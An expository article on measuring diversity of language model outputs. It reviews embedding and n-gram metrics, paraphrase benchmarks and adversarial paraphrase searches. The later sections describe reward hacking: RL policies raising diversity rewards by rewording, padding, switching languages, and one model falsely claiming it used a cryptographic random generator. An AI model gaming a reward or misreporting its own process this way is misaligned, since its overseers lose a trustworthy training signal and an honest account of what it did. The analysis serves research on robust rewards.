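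Zhang and colleagues also plot the scores of 200 sets to show that the Chamfer distance separates original sets from paraphrased ones better than Self-BLEU does. For the paraphrased group, they chose the version in which every sentence has a paraphrase in the same set. The Chamfer distance would be 0 for these sets if the embeddings were perfect, so the plot shows the metric at its best.

The Chamfer distance and the order-0.5 Vendi Score are clearly more accurate than mean cosine distance on well-formed sets from GPT-4-turbo, but their lead is smaller or absent with the other generators. For sets from Qwen2.5-14B, the Vendi Score leads by only 0.6 points, and the Chamfer distance falls 4.2 points behind mean cosine distance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Vendi Score leads by 2.5 points and the Chamfer distance trails by 0.8. The Vendi Score is the safest choice of the three metrics, but its advantage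 can be very small.

### Variety, balance and disparity

The sets in these examples differ in variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of categories, so a set with three ideas has more variety than a set with two. Balance is how evenly the set is split among the categories. Disparity is the distance between the categories, so Rome and a week at home have more disparity than Rome and Florence.

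Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench, a benchmark that changes one of these components at a time to test how 21 embedding-based measures respond. Each collection contains 10,000 items. In the text version, the items are English Wikipedia sentences and the categories are topics such as anthropology, which are grouped into broader domains such as the humanities.

| Component | What changes over the five levels | What stays the same |
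|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics | Equal shares, 10 domains |
| Balance | From equal shares to one topic with 50% of the sentences and four more with 30% | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 domains | 50 topics, equal shares |

For each component, Su and colleagues built five such sequences with different random seeds. They computed the Spearman correlation between the level and the score in each sequence and averaged the results. With five levels, ranking two adjacent levels in the wrong order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. A simulated version of the test replaces the sentences with random points in nested clusters, so it doesn't use an embedding model.

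On the simulated data, six measures average at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between seeds. Mean pairwise distance is one of them. No measure reaches that standard on Wikipedia sentences, where the average correlation of mean pairwise distance falls to about half of its simulated value. The best measure in each of the four families does much better:

| Measure | What it computes | Average correlation on Wikipedia text |
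|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each item's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Total squared distance of items from the centres of automatically found clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Mean distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of different items | 0.77 |

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, despite its popularity, and recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice. This is good advice for large collections that span many topics. For a handful of responses to one prompt, however, the formula for Graph Entropy has a serious flaw. With $d_{ij}$ for the distance between items $i$ and $j$, it divides each distance by the sum of all distances from the same item, then adds up the entropies of the resulting shares:

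$$f_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k}d_{ik}},\qquad \text{GraphEntropy}(S)=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}f_{ij}\log f_{ij}$$

The division removes the scale of the distances. Four paraphrases that are all 0.1 apart have the same shares as four ideas that are all 1.0 apart, so both sets score $4\log 3\approx4.39$. Replacing one of the four ideas with a paraphrase at distance 0.1 from another lowers the score to 3.90. Graph Entropy would then rank a set with one idea in four wordings above a set with three different ideas. This can't happen so easily in the Wikipedia collections, which always contain both close and distant sentences. Ignoring the scale may help there, by reducing the influence of a few unusually remote topics.

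MST Dispersion, which Su and colleagues recommend for disparity and as one of two choices for variety, looks more suitable for small sets. Like PLDiv, it uses the shortest network of links that connects all the items, but it adds the link lengths without squaring them. With error-free distances, it equals the number of distinct ideas minus one, however unevenly the set is split. But each link between paraphrases at distance 0.1 adds 0.1, so ten rewordings of one idea score 0.9, almost as much as two different ideas. PLDiv squares the lengths, so the same ten rewordings score only 0.09, apart from a constant factor.

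EmbDivBench can't show how any of the measures handle paraphrases, because its categories are topics. Two sentences about anthropology fall in the same category even if one describes horse-breeding tribes and the other a method of fieldwork. Different topics also have different vocabularies, so a measure might respond to the words alone. The benchmark includes no word-based metric for comparison. The smallest increase in variety it tests is from 10 topics to 20.

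The topic labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not support their assigned topic. A sentence about an engineer's studies in Dresden, for example, had the label "Prisons" because he had invented a metal detector that prisons use. The error rate didn't vary substantially across levels within a component, so the errors probably weakened the correlations without favouring one end of the scale.

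### Changing the embedding model

Su and colleagues used MiniLM, a small model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together, for their main results. They repeated the text experiment with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral-7B. With all three models, graph-based measures were the best family on average, distance-based measures were the worst, and disparity was the hardest component.

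The results for individual measures were less stable. Mean pairwise distance tracked both variety and balance poorly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5 it tracked balance well but variety poorly. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three models, the correlation with disparity was 0.61 for Graph Entropy and 0.70 for MST Dispersion, so they recommend MST Dispersion for disparity even though it did worse with MiniLM.

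A fourth model provided a useful control. It represents writing style, and no combining rule could recover the diversity of topics from its embeddings.

Su and colleagues consider MiniLM the most appropriate of the three models for their main conclusions because the other two are optimised for search. But a ranking of combining rules obtained with one embedding model may not hold for another, so the model and rule have to be tested together. The benchmark also compares only the order of scores, so it doesn't show whether a cutoff chosen with one model would work with another.

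### Comparing solutions step by step

For long mathematical solutions, one alternative is to compare the steps of the reasoning instead of embedding each solution whole. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, developed a metric of the same name that works as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen3-14B, summarises each solution as a short list of steps.
2. An embedding model turns every step summary into a vector.
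3. For each step in the shorter list, the procedure finds the closest step in the longer list.
4. The score is the average of these smallest distances.

With $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for the embedded steps of the shorter solution and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ for those of the longer one, the distance is

$$D(S_A,S_B)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\big(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big)$$

The comparison ignores the order of the steps and any extra steps in the longer solution, so a more detailed account of the same method should get a low score. But every step in the shorter solution has equal weight. If two solutions share four routine steps and differ by 0.5 in the one step that contains the idea, their distance is only 0.1.

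Ju and colleagues tested the metric on 100 problems with at least ten long solutions each. Every method selected the two solutions it scored as most different, and a separate LLM judge decided whether they used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full solutions | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B choosing from summaries | 44% |
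| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

Summarising alone accounts for eight of the 13 points gained over full-solution embeddings. The other five come from comparing separate steps, but with 100 problems, that gain is too small to establish that comparing steps helps.

The success rate also looks surprisingly high. Ju and colleagues drew the 100 problems from a set of 1,600. In an earlier check of that set, a Qwen3-14B judge found that for 58% of the problems, all solutions followed essentially the same strategy. That leaves only about 42% that should contain a pair with different strategies, yet the metric found one in 53%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the first judge missed alternative strategies, or the second counted smaller differences as new ones.

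To choose problems for a training set, Ju and colleagues needed to combine the distances between many solutions. They rejected the plain average because a cluster of identical solutions can dilute it. Instead, they computed the average distance from each solution to all the others and took the largest of these averages:

$$\text{Score}(P)=\max_i\ \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}D(S_i,S_j)$$

The two rules behave very differently on ten solutions to one problem if we again use distances of 0 and 1:

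| Ten solutions | Mean pairwise distance | Largest average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine the same, one different | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Two approaches, five solutions each | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ten different approaches | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maximum distance works well for finding problems that have at least one alternative solution. It would be a misleading measure of diversity, because a set with a single outlier scores the same as a set with ten different approaches.

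Training a Qwen3-4B model on 100 problems with three selected solutions each, rather than 300 problems with one random solution each, raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by an average of 2.80 points. The two training sets differ in the number of solutions per problem as well as in how the solutions were chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the metric.

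### Two approaches against three

A metric can agree well with people when the sets differ greatly and still fail on finer differences. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems in which copies of a language model discuss and revise one another's answers, one of them designed to keep the answers varied. People judged that system's output more diverse on 35 of 40 creative tasks, and the Vendi Score agreed with people in 88% of cases. But 35 out of 40 is also 88%, so a metric that always favoured this system, regardless of the text, would have done equally well. The check supports the overall comparison but gives little evidence of how well the Vendi Score ranks individual sets.

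Lee and colleagues designed a test with graded differences. They took problems from the MATH collection that have at least three known approaches and sampled 32 solutions to each problem from the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-32B. An LLM judge grouped the correct solutions by approach. They then built pairs of sets from these groups, usually with four solutions per set, in which one set covers $n$ approaches and the other $n+1$. They divided the solutions in each set as evenly as possible among its approaches to keep differences in balance between the two sets small.

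The test statistic, concordance, is the share of pairs in which the metric $D$ gives the higher score to the set with more approaches:

$$C(D)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\Big[D\big(S_{\text{high}}^{(b)}\big)>D\big(S_{\text{low}}^{(b)}\big)\Big]$$

Each problem contributes $B=500$ comparisons, and Lee and colleagues average the result over problems. Guessing would give 0.5. The number of usable problems shrinks as the test becomes more demanding, since a model must have found enough approaches:

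| Comparison | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 102 | 178 | 130 |
| Two against three | 92 | 112 | 96 |
| Three against four | 57 | 58 | 60 |

Lee and colleagues tested five metrics. Bigram distance and Self-BLEU compare words, and cosine distance compares embeddings of whole solutions. Distinct-Equations is the share of equations in the set that are not repeats. Reasoning Path Divergence compares summarised steps, as Ju and colleagues intended. Lee and colleagues average it over all pairs.

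All five metrics worked well for distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two. Their concordance dropped substantially for two against three and for three against four, with all three generator models. The drop persisted with sets of six solutions and with problems from OlympiadBench, a harder collection. Lee and colleagues also tried two general-purpose embedding models and two designed for computer code, and cosine distance still did worse on the finer comparisons.

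We would expect averaging to cause part of this drop. With error-free distances and sets of four, the mean pairwise distance is 0 for one approach, 0.67 for two, 0.83 for three and 1.00 for four. The gap between one approach and two is therefore four times as large as each of the other gaps. Suppose that a metric assigns a larger distance to a pair with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach 75% of the time, with independent, normally distributed errors. Averaging over the six pairs in each set would then rank 86% of the comparisons between one approach and two correctly, but only 61% of those between two and three or between three and four, even though the distances are equally accurate in every comparison.

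Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the distances, not to how the metrics combine them. Their evidence is that concordance for individual pairs of solutions was in a similar range to that for one approach against two. The distances are clearly unreliable, but this check doesn't rule out the effect of averaging, because the same errors matter more when the gap is small. The combining rule and the similarity model both contribute to the result.

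The more elaborate metrics were also disappointing at comparing individual pairs. Cosine distance did worst for all three generators, and bigram distance did best for two of them. Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than bigram overlap, even though it uses a language model to extract the steps. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, since Ju and colleagues worked with long chains of reasoning and asked only for the most different pair. But it shows that the advantage they found doesn't carry over to every kind of solution.

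Two other factors may have widened the drop. The finer comparisons use different problems, because only some problems have solutions with three or four approaches. They also depend more on the judge, because a set of four solutions is correctly labelled as four approaches only if all six pairs differ, which leaves more chances for error.

A metric that ranks 61% of pairs of sets correctly may still be good enough to compare two models, because random errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over several hundred problems, but systematic errors remain. If one model's solutions vary more in wording than the other's, a metric that responds to wording will consistently score that model higher, and a larger sample will only make the wrong result look more certain.

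## Adversarial pairs: the same substance reworded, and different substance in shared words

Any language model may benefit from a metric's errors by chance, but a policy trained on a diversity score can learn to cause them. Testing the metric on ordinary paraphrases provides little evidence about this risk, because training favours the rewordings that score highest rather than typical ones.

### Typical rewordings and the highest-scoring ones

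Let $P(y)$ be all the rewordings that keep the meaning of a response $y$, and let $d$ be the metric's distance between two texts. Someone who tests the metric on randomly drawn paraphrases estimates its average-case error, but an optimiser pushes towards the worst case:

$$\text{average case}=\mathbb E_{y'\sim q}\big[d(y,y')\big],\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{y'\in P(y)}d(y,y')$$

Here $q$ describes the paraphrases that the people or models behind the test tend to write. Suppose that the distances of these paraphrases from the original are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a truly different answer lies 0.25 away. The metric looks good because only about one paraphrase in 740 reaches 0.25, and a test with 100 paraphrases would contain no such case 87% of the time. But in 100 training steps like those Lee and colleagues ran, with 128 problems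 per step and eight attempts at each, a policy produces 102,400 solutions. Even if only a tenth of them were rewordings of this sort, about 14 would score as high as a new answer, and each update would make that way of writing more probable.

A policy may not reach the true maximum, because training can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the penalty for drifting from the original model restrains it further. The worst case is therefore an upper limit on the error, and the error in training should fall between the average and that limit.

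An experiment on question answering illustrates that the average doesn't determine the worst case. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that other models would answer them wrongly. They used only questions that the answering model had got right in the original wording, and they counted a failure only if an LLM judge confirmed that the rewording kept the meaning. The table gives the error rates on one dataset, SimpleQuestions. The last column gives the rate we would expect from five attempts if every rewording had the same independent chance of causing an error.

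| Answering model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |

Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same error rate on a single rewording, but five attempts at rewording produce at least one error on 87% of questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 51% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's errors cluster on particular questions, while Qwen2.5-3B gets almost any question wrong in some wording. A diversity metric's errors could follow either pattern. If they cluster, a policy can exploit the metric only on some prompts. If they depend on the wording, a policy can exploit it on nearly every prompt, even when the metric's average error is low.

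### Solutions reworded at two levels

Ordinary rewording can make a metric fail, as Lee and colleagues showed with their human-labeled mathematical solutions. They generated three paraphrases of each solution, using two levels of change, neither of which should affect the approach. A local rewrite alters wording or notation, for example from $y=mx+b$ to $mx-y+b=0$. A stronger rewrite also alters the presentation of the whole solution, for example from a wordy explanation to a compact one.

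Lee and colleagues then compared the distances between rewritten solutions that share an approach with the distances between original solutions that take different approaches. A metric that tracks approaches should place the solutions with different approaches further apart. Local rewrites were enough to make both bigram distance and cosine distance place the solutions with the same approach further apart instead. Lee and colleagues plot the distributions but don't give an error rate, so the result is stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

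Their notation example shows how this happens with bigram distance, which is one minus the fraction of distinct neighbouring word pairs that appear in both texts. Split at the spaces, "y = mx + b" has four pairs of neighbouring symbols and "mx - y + b = 0" has six. They share only "+ b", so the distance is $1-1/9\approx0.89$, although both equations describe the same line. Changing the first equation to "y = mx - b" gives a different line, but the two versions share two of their six distinct pairs, so the distance is only 0.67.

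Local changes produced most of the distortion, and the stronger rewrites added little to the distance. Stripping the formatting or making the policy use a fixed template would therefore leave most of the distortion in place, because local changes would survive both measures. Local changes are also easy for a policy to learn, since it can keep its usual length and structure and vary a few symbols.

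Lee and colleagues reworded only the solutions that share an approach. Rewording the others would probably have increased their distances too, so the test doesn't show that the metrics are insensitive to approach. It does match the situation in training, where a policy can raise its score either by rewording a familiar solution or by finding a new one. Lee and colleagues also didn't select their rewrites for high scores, and doing so could only have widened the gap.

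### When the setup outweighs the idea

Metrics also make the opposite mistake and give low scores to responses that differ in substance. Most correct solutions to a problem restate its conditions, begin with the same steps and format the answer in the same way. Lee and colleagues call this material shared scaffolding. To measure it, they take each word $w$ and compute $p(w)$, the share of correct solutions to the problem that contain it. They average this over the words $T_i$ of each solution, and then over the $n$ solutions:

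$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{|T_i|}\sum_{w\in T_i}p(w)$$

The median overlap across their 20 annotated problems was 61.2%. They split the problems at the median and checked how well bigram distance and cosine distance told pairs with the same approach from pairs with different approaches. Both metrics did substantially worse on the problems with more overlap.

The 61.2% overlap includes not only shared setup but also common words such as "the", symbols such as "=", and words that solutions share because they follow the same approach. A problem that nearly everyone solves the same way will therefore have a high overlap even if its setup is short. Each half has only ten problems, so other differences between the halves could also have contributed to the result. The explanation is still plausible, because shared text dilutes the differences between two solutions.

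To see how this dilution combines with rewording, suppose each solution contains 100 different word pairs, 60 from the setup and 40 from the reasoning. Two solutions with the same approach share 30 of the 40 reasoning pairs, and two with different approaches share none of them.

| Two solutions | Shared word pairs | Bigram distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach, same setup | 60 + 30 | 0.18 |
| Different approaches, same setup | 60 + 0 | 0.57 |
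| Same approach, setup reworded so that 20 pairs still match | 20 + 30 | 0.67 |

The metric ranks the pairs correctly when the setup is unchanged. But the setup makes up most of the text, so a policy in this example could raise its score more by rewording the setup and keeping the same mathematics than by replacing the whole line of reasoning.

The two mistakes also affect training differently. Counting rewording as diversity rewards the policy for rewording, while missing a new idea in familiar words removes a reward for finding one. A metric that avoids the first mistake can still be useless as a reward because of the second, so a test needs examples of both.

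### Word swaps

The simplest way to change a sentence's substance while keeping its words is to reorder them. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs built on this principle. One example compares flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. The table pairs "Flights from New York to Florida" with each of two other sentences and shows distinct-n for each pair.

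| Second sentence | Same meaning? | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to Florida from NYC | Yes | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Flights from Florida to New York | No | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both versions of the metric rank the paraphrase as more diverse than the flight in the opposite direction. On distinct-1, the opposite flight scores no higher than an exact copy of the original sentence.

To produce such pairs in large numbers, Zhang, Baldridge and He labelled the words of a sentence by grammatical role and marked the names of people, places and organisations. A program then filled each position with a word or phrase of the same kind from the same sentence, and a language model scored the candidates for naturalness. Only about 3% of source sentences yielded an acceptable swap. People corrected or rejected the results, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair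 meant the same thing. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

Swapping changed the meaning in 67% of the pairs from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and 88% of those from Wikipedia. With only swapped pairs in the dataset, a classifier could have done well by always answering "different". Zhang, Baldridge and He therefore added pairs made by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly keeps the meaning while changing a few words or their order.

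After training on ordinary question pairs from Quora, BERT classified over 90% of such pairs correctly but only 33% of the PAWS pairs from the same site. Calling every one of these PAWS pairs a paraphrase would have scored almost the same, since 31.3% of them are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85%. A model that ignores word order couldn't learn the task even from these examples.

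PAWS is less suitable for testing whether a metric can identify a thorough rewording, because its paraphrases also share most of their words. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) raises this objection and uses a second collection, in which the paraphrases share few words with the original and the sentences with a different meaning share many. On that collection, BERT-based similarity metrics clearly favoured the sentences with shared words over the paraphrases.

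### Controlled changes of meaning

A word swap shows that a model missed a difference, but the differences vary from pair to pair. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) makes the change explicit. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule edits one part of the graph, and a generator turns the result back into English. Swapping the animals in "The snake bites the tiger", for example, gives "The tiger bites the snake". This edited sentence, called a foil, is closer to the original in wording than the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", but only the paraphrase keeps its meaning.

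They then test whether an embedding model places the original closer to its paraphrase or to the foil. This is equivalent to a small diversity test, because the mean pairwise distance for a set of two responses is the distance between them. Whenever the model places the original closer to the foil, the diversity metric scores the original and its paraphrase as more diverse than the original and the foil, which are incompatible statements.

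Li, Michail and colleagues tested 29 embedding models with five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Foil at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negate part of the sentence | 29.2% |
| Swap two elements, such as biter and bitten | 20.8% |
| Remove a detail | 10.3% |
| Replace a word with a broader term, such as "snake" with "animal" | 8.7% |

The models made errors most often on opposites and negations. This is a problem for a diversity metric because "yes" and "no" are about as different as two answers can be. An embedding-based score can rate five agreeing answers as more diverse than a set that contains a disagreement.

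The low figures for removed details and broader terms are little evidence that the models can detect mild differences in meaning. Li, Michail and colleagues suggest that the models make fewer errors on broader terms because these change the meaning more subtly, but a subtle change ought to be harder to detect. Their filter is a more likely explanation. They kept a foil only if an NLI model was over 90% confident that it contradicted the original. "The animal bites the tiger" doesn't contradict "The snake bites the tiger", so an edit that worked as intended would normally fail the filter. The few that passed must have changed the meaning more than removing a detail or using a broader term normally would.

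The filter did achieve its main purpose. Two annotators checked 200 foils and found that 98% to 100% had a changed meaning, depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences. But 34% to 45% were less fluent than the original, and a model might recognise a foil by its awkwardness.

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the paraphrases. When Li, Michail and colleagues used paraphrases from PAWS, which have an average word-count similarity of 0.9 to their originals, most models scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. With paraphrases written by ChatGPT, where the similarity averages 0.4, the best model scored 0.80 and the worst 0.34. Rankings on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, the usual reference for comparing embedding models, did not predict these results very well, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

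*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports larger failures on opinions. GPT-4o rewrote 875 statements by real participants twice, once with the same vocabulary and the opposite stance, and once with the same stance and different vocabulary. A base embedding model, sentence-T5-XL, placed the agreeing rewrite closer to the original only 48.3% of the time. Three other models placed the opposing rewrite closer in 70% to 95% of cases, although they had been right 58% to 60% of the time when comparing naturally occurring statements. A model can do slightly better than chance on natural statements by matching words alone. An agreeing rewrite may still give a different reason for the same stance, so some of these placements are wrong about stance but not about content in general.

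Embeddings from a general language model have the same problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares its words but not its meaning, and finds failures in both pretrained models and models trained to follow instructions. Only their later layers separate the paraphrase from the distractor more reliably.

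### Embedding benchmarks after paraphrase

These tests deliberately mismatch wording and meaning. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested how much ordinary rewording affects embedding models' performance on their usual tasks. They had a language model, Gemma-3-27B, paraphrase each benchmark's texts afresh for each of six runs, then compared five embedding models' results with those on the original texts.

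On nine English datasets that test predictions of human similarity ratings, the average correlation fell by 3.9 points out of 100. The averages for individual models fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points, and the score on one dataset, STS12, fell by 10.5. Scores for sorting customer questions by intent fell by 5.8 points, which Frank and Afli attribute to paraphrases that remove telltale keywords. Larger models were not more robust. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.0.

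Some of this decline probably comes from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Gemma rated its own paraphrases at 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, and three other models gave averages from 4.22 to 4.68. People checked paraphrases in only eight languages, none of them English, and their average rating was 4.05. The benchmark's correct answers are based on the original texts, so an embedding model would lose points for reflecting a change in meaning.

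Most of the correlation that Frank and Afli measure survives rewording, but this doesn't show that embedding-based diversity metrics are fairly safe. Frank and Afli don't test diversity metrics, and they measure rank correlation, which would stay the same if rewording added 0.1 to every distance. The mean pairwise distance of every set would still rise by 0.1, and a policy could collect that increase as a reward.

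Their averages also don't show which rewordings caused the largest drops. In an initial analysis on one dataset, they compared three paraphrasing models and found that Gemma, which changed the most words, caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models. Three paraphrasers are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect heavier rewording to cause larger drops. Optimizing a policy for diversity could push it to reword more heavily than Gemma does in ordinary paraphrasing.

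### Searching for adversarial paraphrases

A targeted literature search found no study that looks for the highest-scoring paraphrases against a diversity metric. How one should do this is therefore an inference from related tests, of which the closest concerns a similarity metric. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to write sentences that keep the meaning of a given sentence but get a low score from BLEURT, a neural model trained on human ratings. An NLI model checked that each sentence entailed the other. The payment in dollars was

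$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{mi}}{\big(1+e^{5\cdot\text{BLEURT}}\big)^2}$$

where mi is 1 if both entailments hold and 0 otherwise. An attempt counted as successful if it passed the entailment check and scored at most 0.5.

Participants could revise a sentence and check its value before submitting it, much as a policy tries variations and learns from the reward. One changed "So, can we please get out of here?" to "So is it okay if we please go?", worth 34 cents under the formula. Another changed "Treatment successful." to "The treatment was succesful [sic].", worth 97 cents. The second change is trivial to a reader, but BLEURT scored it as a much larger departure from the original than the first.

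Nighojkar and Licato also trained a language model, T5, to do the task, allowing it up to 50 attempts per sentence. On sentences from a news collection, only 6.1% of its attempts succeeded, but it found at least one successful paraphrase for 56.2% of the sentences. A tester who drew one random attempt per sentence would therefore conclude that the metric rarely fails, even though a search would find a failure for most sentences.

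The same idea can be adapted to a diversity metric as follows:

1. Take prompts with two kinds of reference set, one that repeats a single answer and one that contains several different answers.
2. Generate many rewordings of the single answer, using methods that differ in kind, such as synonyms, changes of notation, new sentence structures, back translation and changes of layout.
3. Discard every rewording that fails a check of meaning which doesn't depend on the metric.
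4. Search the remaining rewordings for the set with the highest score.
5. Compare that score with the score of the set of different answers, and record how it grows with the number of rewordings tried.
6. Repeat the comparison with rewriting methods that played no part in choosing or adjusting the metric.

The search in the fourth step chooses four of 50 rewordings to accompany the original, which allows 230,300 combinations. Adding one rewording at a time, always the one that raises the score most, takes only $50+49+48+47=194$ evaluations. This method may miss the best combination, so its result is a lower bound on what a policy could achieve.

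The search should also look for the highest diversity score among paraphrases that meet a fixed standard of equivalence, because the size of the error matters when the metric is used as a reward. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes an earlier method that samples paraphrases, requires a minimum equivalence score of 0.8, and instead picks the most faithful one that changes a classifier's prediction. That is a sensible way to show that an error exists.

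The check that rewordings preserve meaning must be independent of the metric being tested. Suppose the metric counts entailments with an NLI model, and the tester uses the same model to discard rewordings that don't entail one another. Every surviving set then gets the lowest possible score because of the filter, and the metric appears unaffected by rewording. An embedding metric would have a similar advantage if the tester discarded rewordings that the metric's embedding model placed too far from the original.

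Even an independent check needs to be stricter here than for random paraphrases, because the search tends to select the faulty rewordings that the check missed. If 50 of 1,000 rewordings have changed the meaning, a check that catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects nothing leaves 955 rewordings, five of them faulty. But a metric that works at all will tend to give those five high scores. If the tester keeps the ten highest-scoring rewordings, half of them may be different answers, and the test will count the metric's correct scores as errors. People should therefore read the rewordings that the search selects, rather than a random sample of those that passed.

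Published examples suggest that keeping the meaning fixed while changing the wording is difficult in practice. Nighojkar and Licato found that pairs with lower BLEURT scores were less likely to pass the entailment check, so searching for low-similarity pairs tends to turn up pairs whose meanings differ. Their check also accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". In the experiment on factual questions, Yu and colleagues gave a rewording no reward if an LLM judge found a change in meaning. Their trained generator still kept the meaning in only 87.5% of cases on one dataset, compared with 98.3% for Qwen3-4B, which mostly made near copies.

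A similar search can find answers that share words but differ in meaning. One can apply controlled edits such as negation or role swaps, confirm that the meaning has changed, and keep the versions the metric scores lowest. Comparing these with the highest-scoring paraphrases is a very hard test that probably no current metric would pass without errors. It is more useful to measure how much searching it takes before a paraphrase scores higher than a change in meaning, because a metric that fails after five rewordings is a worse reward than one that fails after 5,000.

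Keeping some rewriting methods out of the training data guards against a metric that has only learned the patterns of the test. Training on adversarial examples raised scores on PAWS from 33% to 85%, but those examples came from the same procedure as the test. In a harder test by Nighojkar and Licato, a paraphrase classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the correct labels on human-written adversarial pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Training on pairs generated by T5 raised this to 0.44, so some of the improvement carried over to rewordings by people. Adding human-written examples raised it to 0.53, but the classifier still got many pairs wrong.

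## What happens when a diversity metric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning can carry out such a search without anyone intending it, because each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most of the published experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Researchers have added diversity rewards to it that range from phrase counts to the verdicts of an LLM judge.

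### New phrases as a reward

Li and colleagues call their method Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning). As in the programming jokes example, it multiplies the quality of each response by a diversity score from an equivalence classifier. They trained the classifier on the annotated pairs from NoveltyBench. Its accuracy was 78%, about the same as that of the benchmark's own classifier, but it accepted up to 8,192 tokens instead of 512.

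To find out whether a simpler metric would do, they replaced the classifier with a count of 4-grams:

$$\text{Div}_{4}(y_i)=\frac{\text{number of 4-grams in }y_i\text{ that occur in no other response}}{\text{number of 4-grams in }y_i}$$

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt. A reward model, a network that scores whole responses, supplied the quality term. In the table, the first two columns show the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The third shows the average number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

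| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Different answers | Distinct-4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 | 93.9 |
| Quality | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 | 92.8 |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 | 95.6 |
| Quality × classifier | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 | 96.0 |

Training on quality alone cut the number of different answers by 61%, but distinct-4 fell by only 1.1 points, so anyone monitoring that metric would have had almost no sign of the loss. The 4-gram reward matched the classifier reward on quality but restored less than half of the lost answers. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier reward, because NoveltyBench counts answers with a classifier trained on the same human annotations. If both classifiers learned the same mistakes, a policy could exploit them to raise both its reward and its benchmark score.

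The published outputs show more varied content, along with some padding. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 all four times. After training with Darling, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, each with a justification. Three of the four justifications mentioned a cryptographically strong random number generator, which the model had almost certainly not used. If a classifier counts a new explanation as a new answer, padding can earn a higher reward.

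*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that multiplying quality by diversity can also rank a worse policy far above a nearly optimal one. Suppose one policy always gives the same perfect answer, with a quality of 1, and another always gives different answers, each with a quality of 0.3. The first has a diversity of 0 and scores 0, while the second has a diversity of 1 and scores 0.3. This happens even if the diversity metric is perfectly accurate.

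The 4-gram reward failed more visibly in mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition problems, scoring quality as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They read the outputs and found that the policy often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. In their example, the response to a geometry problem continues after the final answer with comments on which parts were tough, what was learned and how the problem might extend to four dimensions.

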